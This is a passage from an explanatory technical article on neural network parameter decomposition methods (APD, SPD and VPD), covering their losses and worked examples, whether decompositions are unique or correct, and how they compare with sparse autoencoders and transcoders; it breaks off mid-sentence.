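# Uniqueness and correctness of neural network parameter decompositions, and their comparison with sparse autoencoders

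## What it means for a decomposition to be unique, correct or better

Parameter decomposition is a group of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. These methods split a network's weights into a sum of parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. Researchers propose that these parts are the network's mechanisms, each doing one job in the computation. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to remedy faults they saw in sparse autoencoders and similar tools, which decompose the values a network computes on each input (its activations) rather than its weights. Their proposal raises three questions: whether the weights determine a single set of parts, whether the network uses the parts that the method finds, and whether the result improves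 on sparse autoencoders.

### Weights, activations and rank-one pieces

A neural network is a sequence of layers. In its simplest form, a layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix and then applies a nonlinearity to each number in the result. A common nonlinearity, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, a layer with the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ multiplies the input $(1,3)$ to get $(-1,4)$, which ReLU turns into $(0,4)$. The four entries of the matrix are weights, which training sets and which then stay the same for every input. The numbers $(0,4)$ are activations, which depend on the input.

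Language models repeat this pattern on a larger scale. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a small language model with 67 million parameters in four layers. At each position in the text, the model keeps a list of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP part, which works on one position at a time with a matrix, a nonlinearity and a second matrix. The model has 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert words to numbers and back. A network's weights can be written as one long vector. A parameter component is a vector of the same length, and the components sum to the network's weight vector.

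Whole vectors of that size cost too much memory, so recent methods work with smaller pieces. A rank-one matrix is the product of a write vector $U$ and a read vector $V$, and it does a single thing to an input $x$:

$$(UV^\top)x = U\,(V\cdot x).$$

A rank-one matrix $UV^\top$ takes the dot product of an input $x$ with $V$ and multiplies $U$ by the result. With $V=(1,1)$ and $U=(2,0)$, the input $(1,3)$ gives $(8,0)$, while $(1,-1)$ gives zero because it is at right angles to $V$. A rank-one piece of one weight matrix is called a subcomponent, and several subcomponents may make up one component.

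Every matrix of rank two or more is a sum of rank-one pieces in endlessly many ways. The matrix that copies two numbers unchanged is the sum of a piece that copies the first number and a piece that copies the second. But it is also

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which is just as exact. This is the difficulty from which Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, start: the weights alone do not say which split matches what the model does. The data can sometimes break the tie. If every input has only one nonzero number, the copying pieces do the work one at a time, whereas the diagonal split needs both of its pieces on every input. On inputs that lie along the two diagonals the advantage goes the other way.

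Researchers test whether a network needs a part for a given input by ablating the part, which means removing or shrinking it, and checking whether the output changes. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey, one of the inventors of parameter decomposition, explained the idea to the podcast host Daniel Filan using a car. Removing the brakes affects a drive only when the driver needs to brake, so the brakes are a separable part. Filan then raised the speedometer and the steering wheel, which are both in use whenever the car is moving. He concluded that a decomposition needs inputs varied enough to include some that use one mechanism without the other, and Sharkey agreed.

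Superposition complicates all this. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022) studied networks that store more features (properties of the input) than they have dimensions. For example, a network that must pass five features through two numbers and then recover them can give each feature its own arrow in the plane, pointing to one corner of a regular pentagon. When one feature is on, the readout along its own arrow is 1, while the readouts along the two neighbouring arrows are about 0.31 and those along the other two are about −0.81. Adding a small negative offset and then applying ReLU sets the false readings to zero. The scheme works as long as few features are on at once.

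The weight matrix of that network has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. Braun and colleagues argue that its natural mechanisms are five rank-one matrices, each of which keeps one column and sets the others to zero. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to break a matrix into rank-one pieces, returns at most two here, so it cannot find all five. Parameter decomposition therefore allows more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns.

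### Methods for activations and methods for weights

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on activations recorded at one place in a larger network. An encoder turns each activation vector into a much longer list of values, most of them zero. Each entry in the list, called a latent, has a fixed direction. A decoder adds up the directions of the active (nonzero) latents, each scaled by its value, to rebuild the original vector. Training lowers the squared error of the rebuilt vector while keeping the number of active latents small, either by penalizing their values or by keeping only the $k$ largest. For example, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) sets $k$ to 32, 64 or 128 in SAEs with tens of thousands of latents.

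A per-layer transcoder (PLT) has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. It receives the input of an MLP layer and has to predict the layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs to minimise

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2+\lambda_1\|z(x)\|_1,$$

where $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's prediction, $z(x)$ is the list of latent values and $\lambda_1$ sets the price of activity. One latent in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small responds most to word fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "chenko", apparently a detector for Polish and similar surnames.

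*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that covers all the MLP layers at once. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Training lowers the prediction error summed over all layers, plus a penalty that grows with a latent's value and the length of its write vectors. Substituting the trained CLT for the MLPs produces what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. Their largest one for an 18-layer network chose the same next word-piece as the original on half of their test prompts, but they warn that it may reach its answers by different mechanisms.

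The methods differ mainly in what they describe. An SAE describes what the network represents at a given point in the network. A transcoder describes how one representation leads to the next, but uses a substitute function to do so. In parameter decomposition, the parts add up to the network's own weights, which perform the computation. Goodfire, the company where much of the later development of parameter decomposition took place, says that finding a "Paris feature" in a model, for example, reveals little about how the model builds or uses it.

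The algorithms have changed quickly, from Braun and colleagues' original version through Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, to the 2026 method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), but the requirements have stayed close to the original ones. In VPD there are four:

- Parameter faithfulness: the parts sum to the network's weights.
- Minimality: each input needs as few parts as possible.
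- Mechanistic faithfulness: any set of parts that includes the needed ones reproduces the output.
- Simplicity: each part contains as little machinery as possible.

The families overlap. Cao and colleagues treat a transcoder as a special case of parameter decomposition, since each latent pairs a read vector with a write vector and is active on only some inputs. Their definition is looser, though, because they train the pieces to reproduce a matrix's output on activations that occur in practice, without requiring the pieces to sum to the matrix.

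### Three separate claims

Braun and colleagues criticized SAEs on several grounds. The latents do not seem to be canonical units, because a larger dictionary tends to replace one general latent with several narrow ones (feature splitting). SAEs also reconstruct activations with sizeable errors. Sparsity may be a poor proxy for interpretability, and SAEs do not explain the way latents cluster in related directions. Braun and colleagues thought that a set of parts meeting their own requirements would justify saying that one had identified the network's underlying mechanisms, but that statement combines several claims that need different evidence.

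A decomposition is *unique*, or identifiable in statistical terms, if the requirements and the data admit only one answer, ignoring trivial differences. These include the order of the parts, as well as sign and scale, because doubling $U$ and halving $V$, or flipping the sign of both, leaves the rank-one matrix unchanged. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability guarantee a unique explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and kept it small enough to search exhaustively through the possible explanations of how it does so. Several explanations met the criteria, according to the blog post *Paper Spotlight: Is Interpreting Neural Networks Mathematically Well Defined?* (2025). The study concerned circuits and algorithms read off a network, not sums of weights, so it shows that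 non-uniqueness is a real concern but doesn't settle whether parameter decompositions are unique.

A decomposition is *correct* if its parts are the ones the network uses. Which parts those are is a fact about the network that the designer may know for a toy model but nobody knows for a large one.

A decomposition is *better* than another if it scores higher on a stated criterion. Paulo and colleagues compared an SAE with a plain transcoder on a language model of 160 million parameters, with 32 latents active at a time. The transcoder was better for explanation, scoring 85.4% against the SAE's 74.6% on one test of how accurate written explanations of the latents are. But it was worse for reconstruction, since putting it into the model raised the prediction loss by 1.23%, against 1.10% for the SAE. A transcoder with an added linear shortcut did better than the SAE on both criteria, scoring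 86.4% and raising the loss by 0.73%.

None of the three properties implies another. In the example of five features in two dimensions, there is exactly one decomposition in which each part is a single row of the matrix, and its two parts sum exactly to the weights. Yet each row mixes all five features, so if Braun and colleagues are right about the mechanisms, this unique decomposition is wrong. It is also no better on sparsity, because an input with one active feature generally needs both rows but only one of the five column pieces. Braun and colleagues similarly object that neuron-by-neuron descriptions of real networks are perfectly accurate but long, and are built from units that each have several unrelated functions.

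Under a weaker requirement, the parts need only sum to the weights. The five column pieces still qualify and are as correct as before, but the two rows and any number of arbitrary splits also qualify. A researcher could therefore have the right decomposition and be unable to identify it from the requirements alone.

A high score does not show that a decomposition is correct either. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) say good reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient for their parts to reflect how the network computes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network that evaluates a logical formula by a known route of several steps. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) matched the network's behaviour but replaced the multi-step route with a sum of one-step shortcuts, and common sparsity penalties can give this incorrect account a better score than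 the correct one. A top score also does not guarantee uniqueness, since two training runs that start from different random values could reach it with different parts.

Correctness raises a further difficulty because it presupposes that a network has true mechanisms to find. The researchers who developed parameter decomposition speak freely of "ground truth" mechanisms in toy models but are more guarded about large ones. Braun and colleagues write of finding a network's mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist". Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) consider parts that meet all their requirements to be strong candidates for the ground truth, but add in a footnote that this requires first accepting the philosophical claim that non-toy networks have such mechanisms at all.

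Filan asked whether the method uncovers a true decomposition or constructs a convenient one, and Sharkey said he had not made up his mind. He acknowledged that even for a hand-designed network, the designer's account might be only the best of several equivalent descriptions, preferred because it uses fewer and simpler parts. If so, a correct decomposition of a large network is its shortest description, and whether the network has one definite set of mechanisms depends on whether any other description is equally short.

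## How parameter decomposition methods search for components

Parameter decomposition methods turn this preference for short descriptions into a loss, a number that measures how badly a set of candidate parts breaks the requirements. The parts start from random values, and gradient descent adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, while the trained network, or target network, stays fixed. The difficult requirement is that each input should need few parts. Testing this exactly would take one run of the network for every combination of parts that might be removed, and thirty parts already have more than a billion combinations. The three main algorithms differ mostly in how they avoid running every combination.

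### APD: whole weight vectors ranked by gradient

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues released in January 2025, decomposes the target network's weights $\theta^*$ into whole parameter components $P_c$. A faithfulness loss penalises the squared difference between the sum of the components and $\theta^*$.

For each input $x$, APD estimates how much each component matters. It runs the target network once and computes the gradient of every output $f_o$, meaning the rate at which that output changes as each weight changes. A component's attribution is then

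$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial f_o(x,\theta^*)}{\partial \theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2},$$

where $i$ runs over the weights and $d$ is the number of outputs. The inner sum predicts how far output $o$ would move if the component vanished, and the rest of the formula takes the root mean square over all outputs. APD keeps the $k$ components with the largest attributions, runs the network with only their sum as its weights, and penalises any difference from the original output. In practice $k$ is an average over a batch (a group of inputs processed at once), so one input can use more components than another.

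A third loss favours simple components by penalising a power of each matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. This penalty pushes each component to have low rank and span few layers.

APD worked on toy networks but was unlikely to scale to much larger ones, and memory was the most obvious obstacle. Each APD component stores one number for every weight being decomposed. The language model decomposed in later work has about 28 million weights outside its embedding tables, so ten thousand components would need 280 billion numbers. Braun and colleagues estimated that, in the worst case, the requirement would grow roughly with the square of the network's size, though they expected more efficient versions to be possible.

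The attributions were also unreliable because a gradient describes the effect of changing a weight slightly, not of removing a component altogether. Suppose a network chooses between two answers by converting a score into a probability, and one component supplies the whole score of 10. The network gives its answer a probability of 0.99995. The curve is almost flat there, so the gradient predicts that removing the component would lower the probability by about 0.0005, but removing it actually lowers the probability to 0.5. APD would rank this component near the bottom, leave it out of the reduced run and train the wrong components to perform its function.

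Choosing $k$ was also difficult, because it requires knowing in advance how many mechanisms an input typically needs, which nobody knows for a real network. In one toy network with 100 input features, each present 1% of the time, the natural choice was $k=1$, or one component per input on average. But some batches then contained more active features than the number of components APD could keep, and more of the components came to handle two features. When Braun and colleagues raised $k$ to 1.28, APD could keep more components than it needed, which encouraged it to split some single features across several components.

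A subtler weakness of APD is that it never ran networks with partly removed components during training and relied on attributions instead. Braun and colleagues wanted unneeded components to be removable in any combination, partly or fully, because a weaker rule admits absurd solutions. For example, each component could be a specialist network for one task, built without any regard to how the target network works, except for one filler component that holds the difference between the target's weights and the sum of the specialists. This set sums exactly to the target, and a single specialist handles each input. It passes every test that removes all the unneeded components at once, yet its components may have nothing to do with the target's mechanisms. Switching the filler half on would expose the problem, since the specialist plus half the filler is neither the specialist nor the target.

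### SPD: learned importances and random masks

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, replaces the attributions with actual ablations. It also replaces whole vectors with rank-one subcomponents, which solves most of the memory problem. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, a subcomponent's read and write vectors contain 3,840 numbers in total, while the full matrix contains about 2.4 million.

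The central quantity is the causal importance $g_c(x)$, a prediction between 0 and 1 of how far subcomponent $c$ must be kept on input $x$. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) gave each subcomponent its own tiny neural network, which receives a single number, the dot product of the read vector with the incoming activations, and returns $g_c$. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad r_c\ \text{uniform between 0 and 1}.$$

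A subcomponent with importance 1 always has mask 1, which keeps it in full. One with importance 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1, so a training step may remove it, shrink it or keep it in full. SPD runs the network with the masked weights and penalises any change in the output.

SPD trains with four losses. The first is APD's faithfulness loss. The second is a reconstruction loss that masks every weight matrix together, and the third masks one matrix at a time, which makes the training signal less noisy. The fourth penalises the importances, because otherwise SPD could satisfy the reconstruction losses by setting every $g_c$ to 1 and never removing anything.

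This design removes the need to choose $k$, since the number of important subcomponents can vary from one input to the next. It also lets nearly every subcomponent receive a training signal on every input, while in APD only the selected ones did. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) add that SPD avoids a problem with APD, whose simplicity loss shrank the components, so that their sum fell short of the target's weights and other components had to make up the difference. SPD penalises the importances, not the size of the weights. An importance that is slightly too low does little damage, because a value of 0.95 permits the removal of up to 5% of a subcomponent but does not require it.

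SPD still had two weaknesses that mattered for language models. First, the only input to a subcomponent's tiny network is how strongly that subcomponent responds, so the network can't account for later layers, which may cancel the effect and make it irrelevant to the output. Second, random masks test the average case. Suppose fifty unneeded subcomponents each add 0.1 to some output and fifty others each subtract 0.1. Together their effects cancel, and random masks typically shift the output by only about 0.3 because the errors mostly cancel too. A mask that removes exactly the fifty negative ones shifts it by 5, but a random search will practically never find that mask.

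In tests, these damaging masks could make a language model's output worse than random if its decomposition had not been trained against them. The 2026 method trains against them directly.

### VPD: masks that do the most damage

adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and its masks. For each weight matrix $W^l$ it adds a remainder $\Delta^l$, which by definition is whatever the subcomponents fail to cover:

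$$W^l=\sum_{c=1}^{C_l}U_c^l(V_c^l)^\top+\Delta^l.$$

The sum is therefore exact at every moment of training. The remainder could become a hiding place for real computation, especially as it may have any rank, so VPD fixes its causal importance at 0. Training must then make the output survive its removal. On a given input, the masked matrix is

$$\widetilde W^l=\sum_{c=1}^{C_l}m_c^l\,U_c^l(V_c^l)^\top+m_\Delta^l\,\Delta^l,\qquad g_c^l\le m_c^l\le 1,\quad 0\le m_\Delta^l\le 1.$$

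In a language model, the importances and masks differ from token to token, so the network in effect uses slightly different weights for each one. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) require the output to stay nearly the same for every permitted choice of masks, which is stricter than requiring this only when all the unimportant components are removed together.

Suppose part A adds 5 to an output and part B subtracts 5. Their net effect is 0, so removing both changes nothing, and a test that only removes them together would give both an importance of 0. But removing A alone lowers the output by 5, and removing B alone raises it by 5. VPD's rule covers every combination of mask values from 0 to 1, including partial removals such as $(0.2, 0.9)$, so it counts both parts as important. An account of the network's computation on that input has to include their cancellation.

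VPD trains the subcomponents and the importances together by lowering a weighted sum of five terms:

$$\mathcal L=\beta_1\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+\beta_2\mathcal L_{\text{stoch}}+\beta_3\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}+\beta_4\mathcal L_{\text{freq}}+\beta_5\mathcal L_{\Delta}.$$

Below, $D$ is the distance between the original and the masked output. For language models it is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A batch has $B$ texts of $T$ positions each, and $s_c=\sum_{b,t}|g_{b,t,c}|^p$ is the total importance of subcomponent $c$ over the batch.

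- Adversarial reconstruction, $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=\max_r D$, keeps the output stable under the most damaging permitted masks that a search can find.
- Stochastic reconstruction, $\mathcal L_{\text{stoch}}$, which is $D$ under random masks, keeps the output stable in the average case and stops training from stalling early on.
- Importance minimality, $\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_c s_c$, pushes as many importances as possible towards 0.
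- Frequency minimality, $\mathcal L_{\text{freq}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c)$, discourages one subcomponent from serving several unrelated purposes.
- The remainder penalty, $\mathcal L_\Delta$, which is the mean square of the entries of all the $\Delta^l$, makes the subcomponents themselves account for nearly all of the weights.

The frequency term looks much like the importance term but, unlike it, favors splitting a subcomponent into pieces that are important at different positions. For example, a subcomponent might be fully important at four of the eight positions in a batch. Splitting it into two subcomponents, each fully important at a different two of those four positions, leaves the importance term unchanged, since $4=2+2$, but reduces the frequency sum from $4\log_2 5\approx 9.3$ to $2\times2\log_2 3\approx 6.3$. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) chose this formula largely by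 experiment and are not confident that it is the best one.

VPD searches for damaging masks by adjusting the numbers $r_c$ with gradient ascent to increase the reconstruction error. After each update, it clips the values to the range from 0 to 1. The importances stay fixed during the search, so they still limit how much of each component it can remove. Each training step includes three of these updates and continues from the previous step's values, because a fresh search for every batch would take too much compute.

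An unlimited search would be too strict. In the example of the hundred small effects, suppose the signs come from superposition and change randomly with every new input. The effects are then interference that the network normally tolerates, but a search that tunes its masks to a single input could still combine them into an error of 5. The same masks would shift the output by only about 0.7 on other inputs. If the same fifty effects were instead negative on every input, the masks would cause the full error on every input, and the decomposition would have a systematic fault.

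Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) want to penalise only systematic faults. In training, each place in the batch keeps its own values of $r_c$ from one batch to the next, so those values apply to a new text at every step. For evaluation, the researchers make all the texts in the batch share the same values and run a search with more steps. They start this search afresh in case the training search has got stuck and no longer finds the worst masks.

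VPD also masks a random subset of the matrices at each position, from one matrix to all of them. A single run then covers a wider range of ablations than SPD's loss, which masks one matrix at a time and would need 24 extra runs of the network for a model with 24 matrices.

### One training step by hand

Consider a layer with a single output and three subcomponents. On the current input they contribute 2, 0.4 and −0.5, and the remainder contributes 0.1, so the output is 2.0. The current importances are $g=(1,0,0.4)$. The permitted masks are then

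$$m_1=1,\qquad 0\le m_2\le1,\qquad 0.4\le m_3\le1,\qquad 0\le m_\Delta\le1.$$

Suppose the random values are $r_2=0.3$, $r_3=0.5$ and $r_\Delta=0.8$. The value of $r_1$ doesn't matter because the first subcomponent's importance is 1. The formula gives $m_3=0.4+0.6\times0.5=0.7$. The second subcomponent and the remainder both have importance 0, so their masks equal their $r$ values. A complete adversarial search finds the masks that produce the largest error. It removes the second subcomponent and the remainder, which lowers the output, and keeps all of the third, because removing any of it would raise the output again and reduce the error.

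| Masks | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | $m_3$ | $m_\Delta$ | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Everything at its minimum | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.04 |
| Random draw | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.85 | 0.0225 |
| Adversarial draw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.25 |

The adversarial error is about eleven times the random one and six times the error from removing as much as possible. Gradient descent can reduce it in two ways. One is to raise $g_2$, since a higher importance rules out the damaging mask. At $g_2=0.5$ the worst permitted squared error drops to 0.09, but the importances sum to 1.9 instead of 1.4, which the minimality terms penalize. The other way, through which the losses shape the parts themselves, is to turn the second subcomponent's read vector so that it responds less to this input, while the other parts adjust to keep the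 sum close to the original matrix.

The mask formula also determines which importances receive a training signal, because a mask changes with its importance at the rate $1-r_c$. In the adversarial draw this rate is 1 for the second subcomponent and 0 for the third. The step therefore corrects the importance of the second subcomponent, whose removal caused the error, while the importance of the third, which stayed whole, gets no signal. The random draw gives a weaker signal to both. A real training step does the same for thousands of subcomponents at every position, and its adversarial search makes only a few moves towards the worst masks.

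### The causal importance network

In VPD, a single large network predicts all the importances. At each position it receives the input activations of all 24 weight matrices, rescaled to a common size and joined into a list of 27,648 numbers. It compresses the list to 2,048 numbers, passes them through eight transformer layers and returns one value for each of the 38,912 subcomponents. A final step sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

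Because the list covers every layer, the prediction for an early subcomponent can account for a later layer cancelling its effect. The network's attention is also bidirectional, so unlike the target model's, it covers the text after a position as well as the text before it. Later text is useful because what a subcomponent computes at one word may matter only to a prediction several words later.

The layer sizes that Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) list imply that this network has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose. Without a safeguard, such a large network could do much of the computation itself by choosing for each input whichever parts happened to produce the right answer. The masks guard against this because the importances set only the lower limit of each mask. Random and adversarial draws then determine how far above that limit each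 mask falls, so the importance network cannot guarantee that an unwanted part stays switched off.

The researchers found that this precaution matters in practice. When the training loss includes runs that use the importances themselves as masks, almost perfect reconstruction on those runs is trivial to achieve. They warn that a good score on these runs would then mean little, so they use them only as a check, not in training.

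Cutting values off at 0 leaves no gradient below that point, so a subcomponent that falls to 0 might never recover. SPD avoided this by shrinking values below 0 instead of cutting them off, which produced slightly negative masks. VPD keeps the masks at 0 or above but still passes a weak gradient back. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) report that, in one of SPD's toy networks, this change largely stopped a high importance penalty from splitting a mechanism into too many pieces. The number of parts that a method finds can therefore depend on its numerical details as well as on the target network.

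### Choices that the user makes

VPD does not require an estimate of how many parts an input uses, but the user must still choose several other settings, including the weights of the loss terms. In the main run on the language model, the two reconstruction terms each had a weight of 0.5, the importance term 0.0002, the frequency term 0.0001 and the remainder penalty 10 million. These weights are not directly comparable because the terms differ greatly in size.

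The importance weight is among the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the output poorly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. The frequency weight interacts with it because raising either increases the pressure towards sparsity. A low frequency weight tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated functions. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) suggest initially setting the frequency weight to half the importance weight. At that ratio, their formulas imply that the frequency term exceeds the importance term for any subcomponent whose total importance in a batch is above 3. Their batches had 32,768 positions, so this applies to every subcomponent in regular use.

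Batch size also matters, because the logarithm in the frequency term contains a total over the batch, not an average. For a subcomponent in regular use, doubling the batch adds about 1 to that logarithm, which has the same effect as raising the importance weight by half. Changing the batch size without adjusting the weights therefore makes the optimization problem somewhat different.

The coefficient on the remainder penalty is much easier to set. At the end of the main run, the penalty made up about 24.0 of a total loss of 24.6, although the subcomponents' sum typically differed from the original by only about 0.0015 per weight. The researchers advise raising the coefficient until the unmasked subcomponents reproduce the model's output almost perfectly, and they say that setting it too high does little harm.

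The user also sets the number of subcomponents for each matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) recommend erring on the high side, because surplus subcomponents end up with importances near 0 everywhere. In their experience, optimisation works best when the number supplied is within about a factor of two of the number needed. Their main run was well outside that range, starting with 38,912 subcomponents and ending with about 10,000 in use. In the second of the model's four layers, only 848 of 9,728 remained in use.

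The query and key matrices, which attention uses to match positions with one another, received fewer subcomponents relative to their dimensions. Each matrix is 768 by 768 but has only 512 subcomponents. A sum of 512 rank-one pieces has a rank of at most 512, so unless the matrix itself has a rank of 512 or less, the subcomponents cannot reproduce it exactly and some of it must stay in the remainder. Parameter decomposition can handle superposition by using more subcomponents than a matrix has dimensions, but this allocation rules that out for the query and key matrices.

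The exponent $p$ controls how strongly the penalty counts intermediate importances. For $g=(1,0,0.4)$, the sum of $|g|^p$ is 1.16 when $p=2$, 1.40 when $p=1$ and 1.69 when $p=0.4$. As $p$ approaches 0, the sum approaches 2, the number of subcomponents with nonzero importance. A small $p$ therefore brings the penalty closer to a count of active subcomponents, but a large $p$ is easier to optimise. VPD lowers $p$ steadily from 2.0 to 0.4 throughout training, so the number of active subcomponents starts high and falls.

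An exponent above 1 would be a mistake in a sparse autoencoder because the penalty would reward splitting latents. With an exponent of 2, for example, splitting a latent with the value 1 into two identical latents with the value 0.5 would lower the sum from 1 to 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) believe that importances avoid this problem. If a needed subcomponent splits into two halves, the network still needs both, so each has an importance near 1 and the penalty rises.

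Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) say that any importance weight above zero should be enough to make the desired decomposition the best solution, provided that training has no noise, numerical precision is unlimited and inactive mechanisms have no effect on the output. Networks with superposition do not meet the last condition, because their inactive circuits still add a little interference. In these networks, the weight sets how large an effect a part must have before the method counts it as used. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) advise users to judge a run mainly by the error under a fresh adversarial search and the average number of active subcomponents (L0). Raising the importance weight generally lowers L0 but increases the error, and the method has no rule for how far to raise it.

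## Mathematical arguments on whether the requirements fix one answer

Even after a user chooses all these settings, several decompositions might meet the requirements equally well. A two-by-two matrix shows how this can happen and what can prevent it.

### One matrix with many exact splits

Take a network that consists of a single matrix with no nonlinearity,

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},$$

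which multiplies the first number of an input by 5 and the second by 3. Choose any two directions $r_1$ and $r_2$ in the plane that have length 1 and are at right angles. For such a pair $r_1r_1^\top+r_2r_2^\top$ is the identity matrix, so

$$W=W r_1r_1^\top+W r_2r_2^\top.$$

Each term is a rank-one subcomponent with read vector $r_i$ and write vector $Wr_i$. As with the matrix that copies two numbers, every rotation of the pair gives another exact split. The two axes give a split that handles each number separately, and the two diagonals give

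$$\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}5&5\\3&3\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}5&-5\\-3&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

All of these decompositions satisfy parameter faithfulness, but minimality can single one out if the inputs are suitable. Suppose every input lies along $r_1$ or $r_2$, and both kinds occur. An input along $r_1$ is perpendicular to $r_2$, so the second subcomponent outputs zero and only the first is needed. Likewise, only the second is needed for an input along $r_2$.

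No other exact split does as well. If unneeded parts must be removable in any combination, the network needs every part whose read vector has a nonzero dot product with the input, because removing that part alone would change the output. So if an input along $r_1$ needs only one part, all the other parts must have read vectors orthogonal to $r_1$. An input along $r_2$ needs a different part, because a rank-one part writes along a single line, and $Wr_1$ and $Wr_2$ lie along different lines. By the same argument, the read vector of the part for $r_1$ must be orthogonal to $r_2$. In two dimensions, that read vector must lie along $r_1$, and the write vector must be $Wr_1$. The data therefore determine the pair, apart from order, sign and scale.

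The input directions need not be at right angles. Inputs along $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ select the read vectors $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, and the split becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&-5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&5\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

When inputs are spread evenly in all directions, counting active parts doesn't favor any pair. An input needs only one part if it falls exactly on one of two lines, and almost no input does, so every pair averages two active parts. Real methods tolerate small errors, which breaks the tie, but for a reason that has little to do with mechanisms. Suppose a part counts as unneeded when removing it moves the output by at most 0.1. For inputs of length 1, the axis split then averages about 1.966 active parts and the diagonal split about 1.969. The axis split's average is lower because one of its parts multiplies by only 3, so that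 part's effect falls below the tolerance more often.

Several decompositions can also tie when the data is highly structured. Suppose the inputs are split equally among four lines, the two axes and the two diagonals. With two parts, each part can handle one line alone, but inputs on the other two lines need both parts. Any two of the four lines can be the ones handled by a single part, so six decompositions tie at an average of 1.5 active parts. The frequency penalty cannot break the tie, because in all six decompositions each part is important on three quarters of the inputs.

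Singular value decomposition always splits this matrix along the axes, whatever the inputs are, because the singular values, 5 and 3, differ. But if the inputs lie along the diagonals, each one activates both parts of the axis split and would activate only one part of the diagonal split. By the standards of parameter decomposition, the singular value decomposition is then wrong, even though it is unique. The matrix does not change with the inputs, so any uniqueness in a parameter decomposition must come from the data and the penalties.

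### The lookup table

Penalising the number of active parts can favour an artificial decomposition with one component per training input. Only one of its components needs to be active on each input, whereas every two-part split of $W$ needs both parts on nearly every input when inputs point in all directions. For an input $x$ of length 1, the component $Wxx^\top$ maps $x$ to exactly $Wx$. A filler component, with importance 0 on every input, makes up the difference between $W$ and the sum of the other components.

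Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) describe the same trick for networks in general, as an extreme version of the specialists and filler that Braun and colleagues wanted to rule out. The components would amount to a lookup table of the training data and would fail on new inputs.

Free ablation, the rule that unimportant parts must be removable in any combination, excludes the table. Let two training inputs be $x=(1,0)$ and $y=(0.6,0.8)$. On $x$, the component made for $x$ gives the correct output $(5,0)$. If the component made for $y$ were unimportant on $x$, keeping it would not change the output. But it adds $(1.8,1.44)$, which makes the output $(6.8,1.44)$, so it must count as important on $x$ too. The same conflict arises for any two inputs that are not at right angles. Nearly every component therefore becomes important on every input, so the decomposition that seemed to need the fewest important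 components per input needs the most.

The rule has a second use, which Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) consider central. If one set of parts explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second input, a network containing both sets still gives the right output on both inputs. Researchers can then combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole network. In the lookup table, these explanations interfere with each other when combined.

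The rule is certain to exclude lookup tables only if it is exact, and VPD relaxes it because of the interference in networks with superposition. A relaxed rule could allow milder lookup tables whose components memorise groups of inputs that hardly interfere. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which ablations people are likely to perform and on which inputs.

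### Circuits that add up to rank one

Limiting each subcomponent to rank one does not guarantee that it does only one job. Two subcomponents with the same write vector add up to

$$UV_1^\top+UV_2^\top=U(V_1+V_2)^\top,$$

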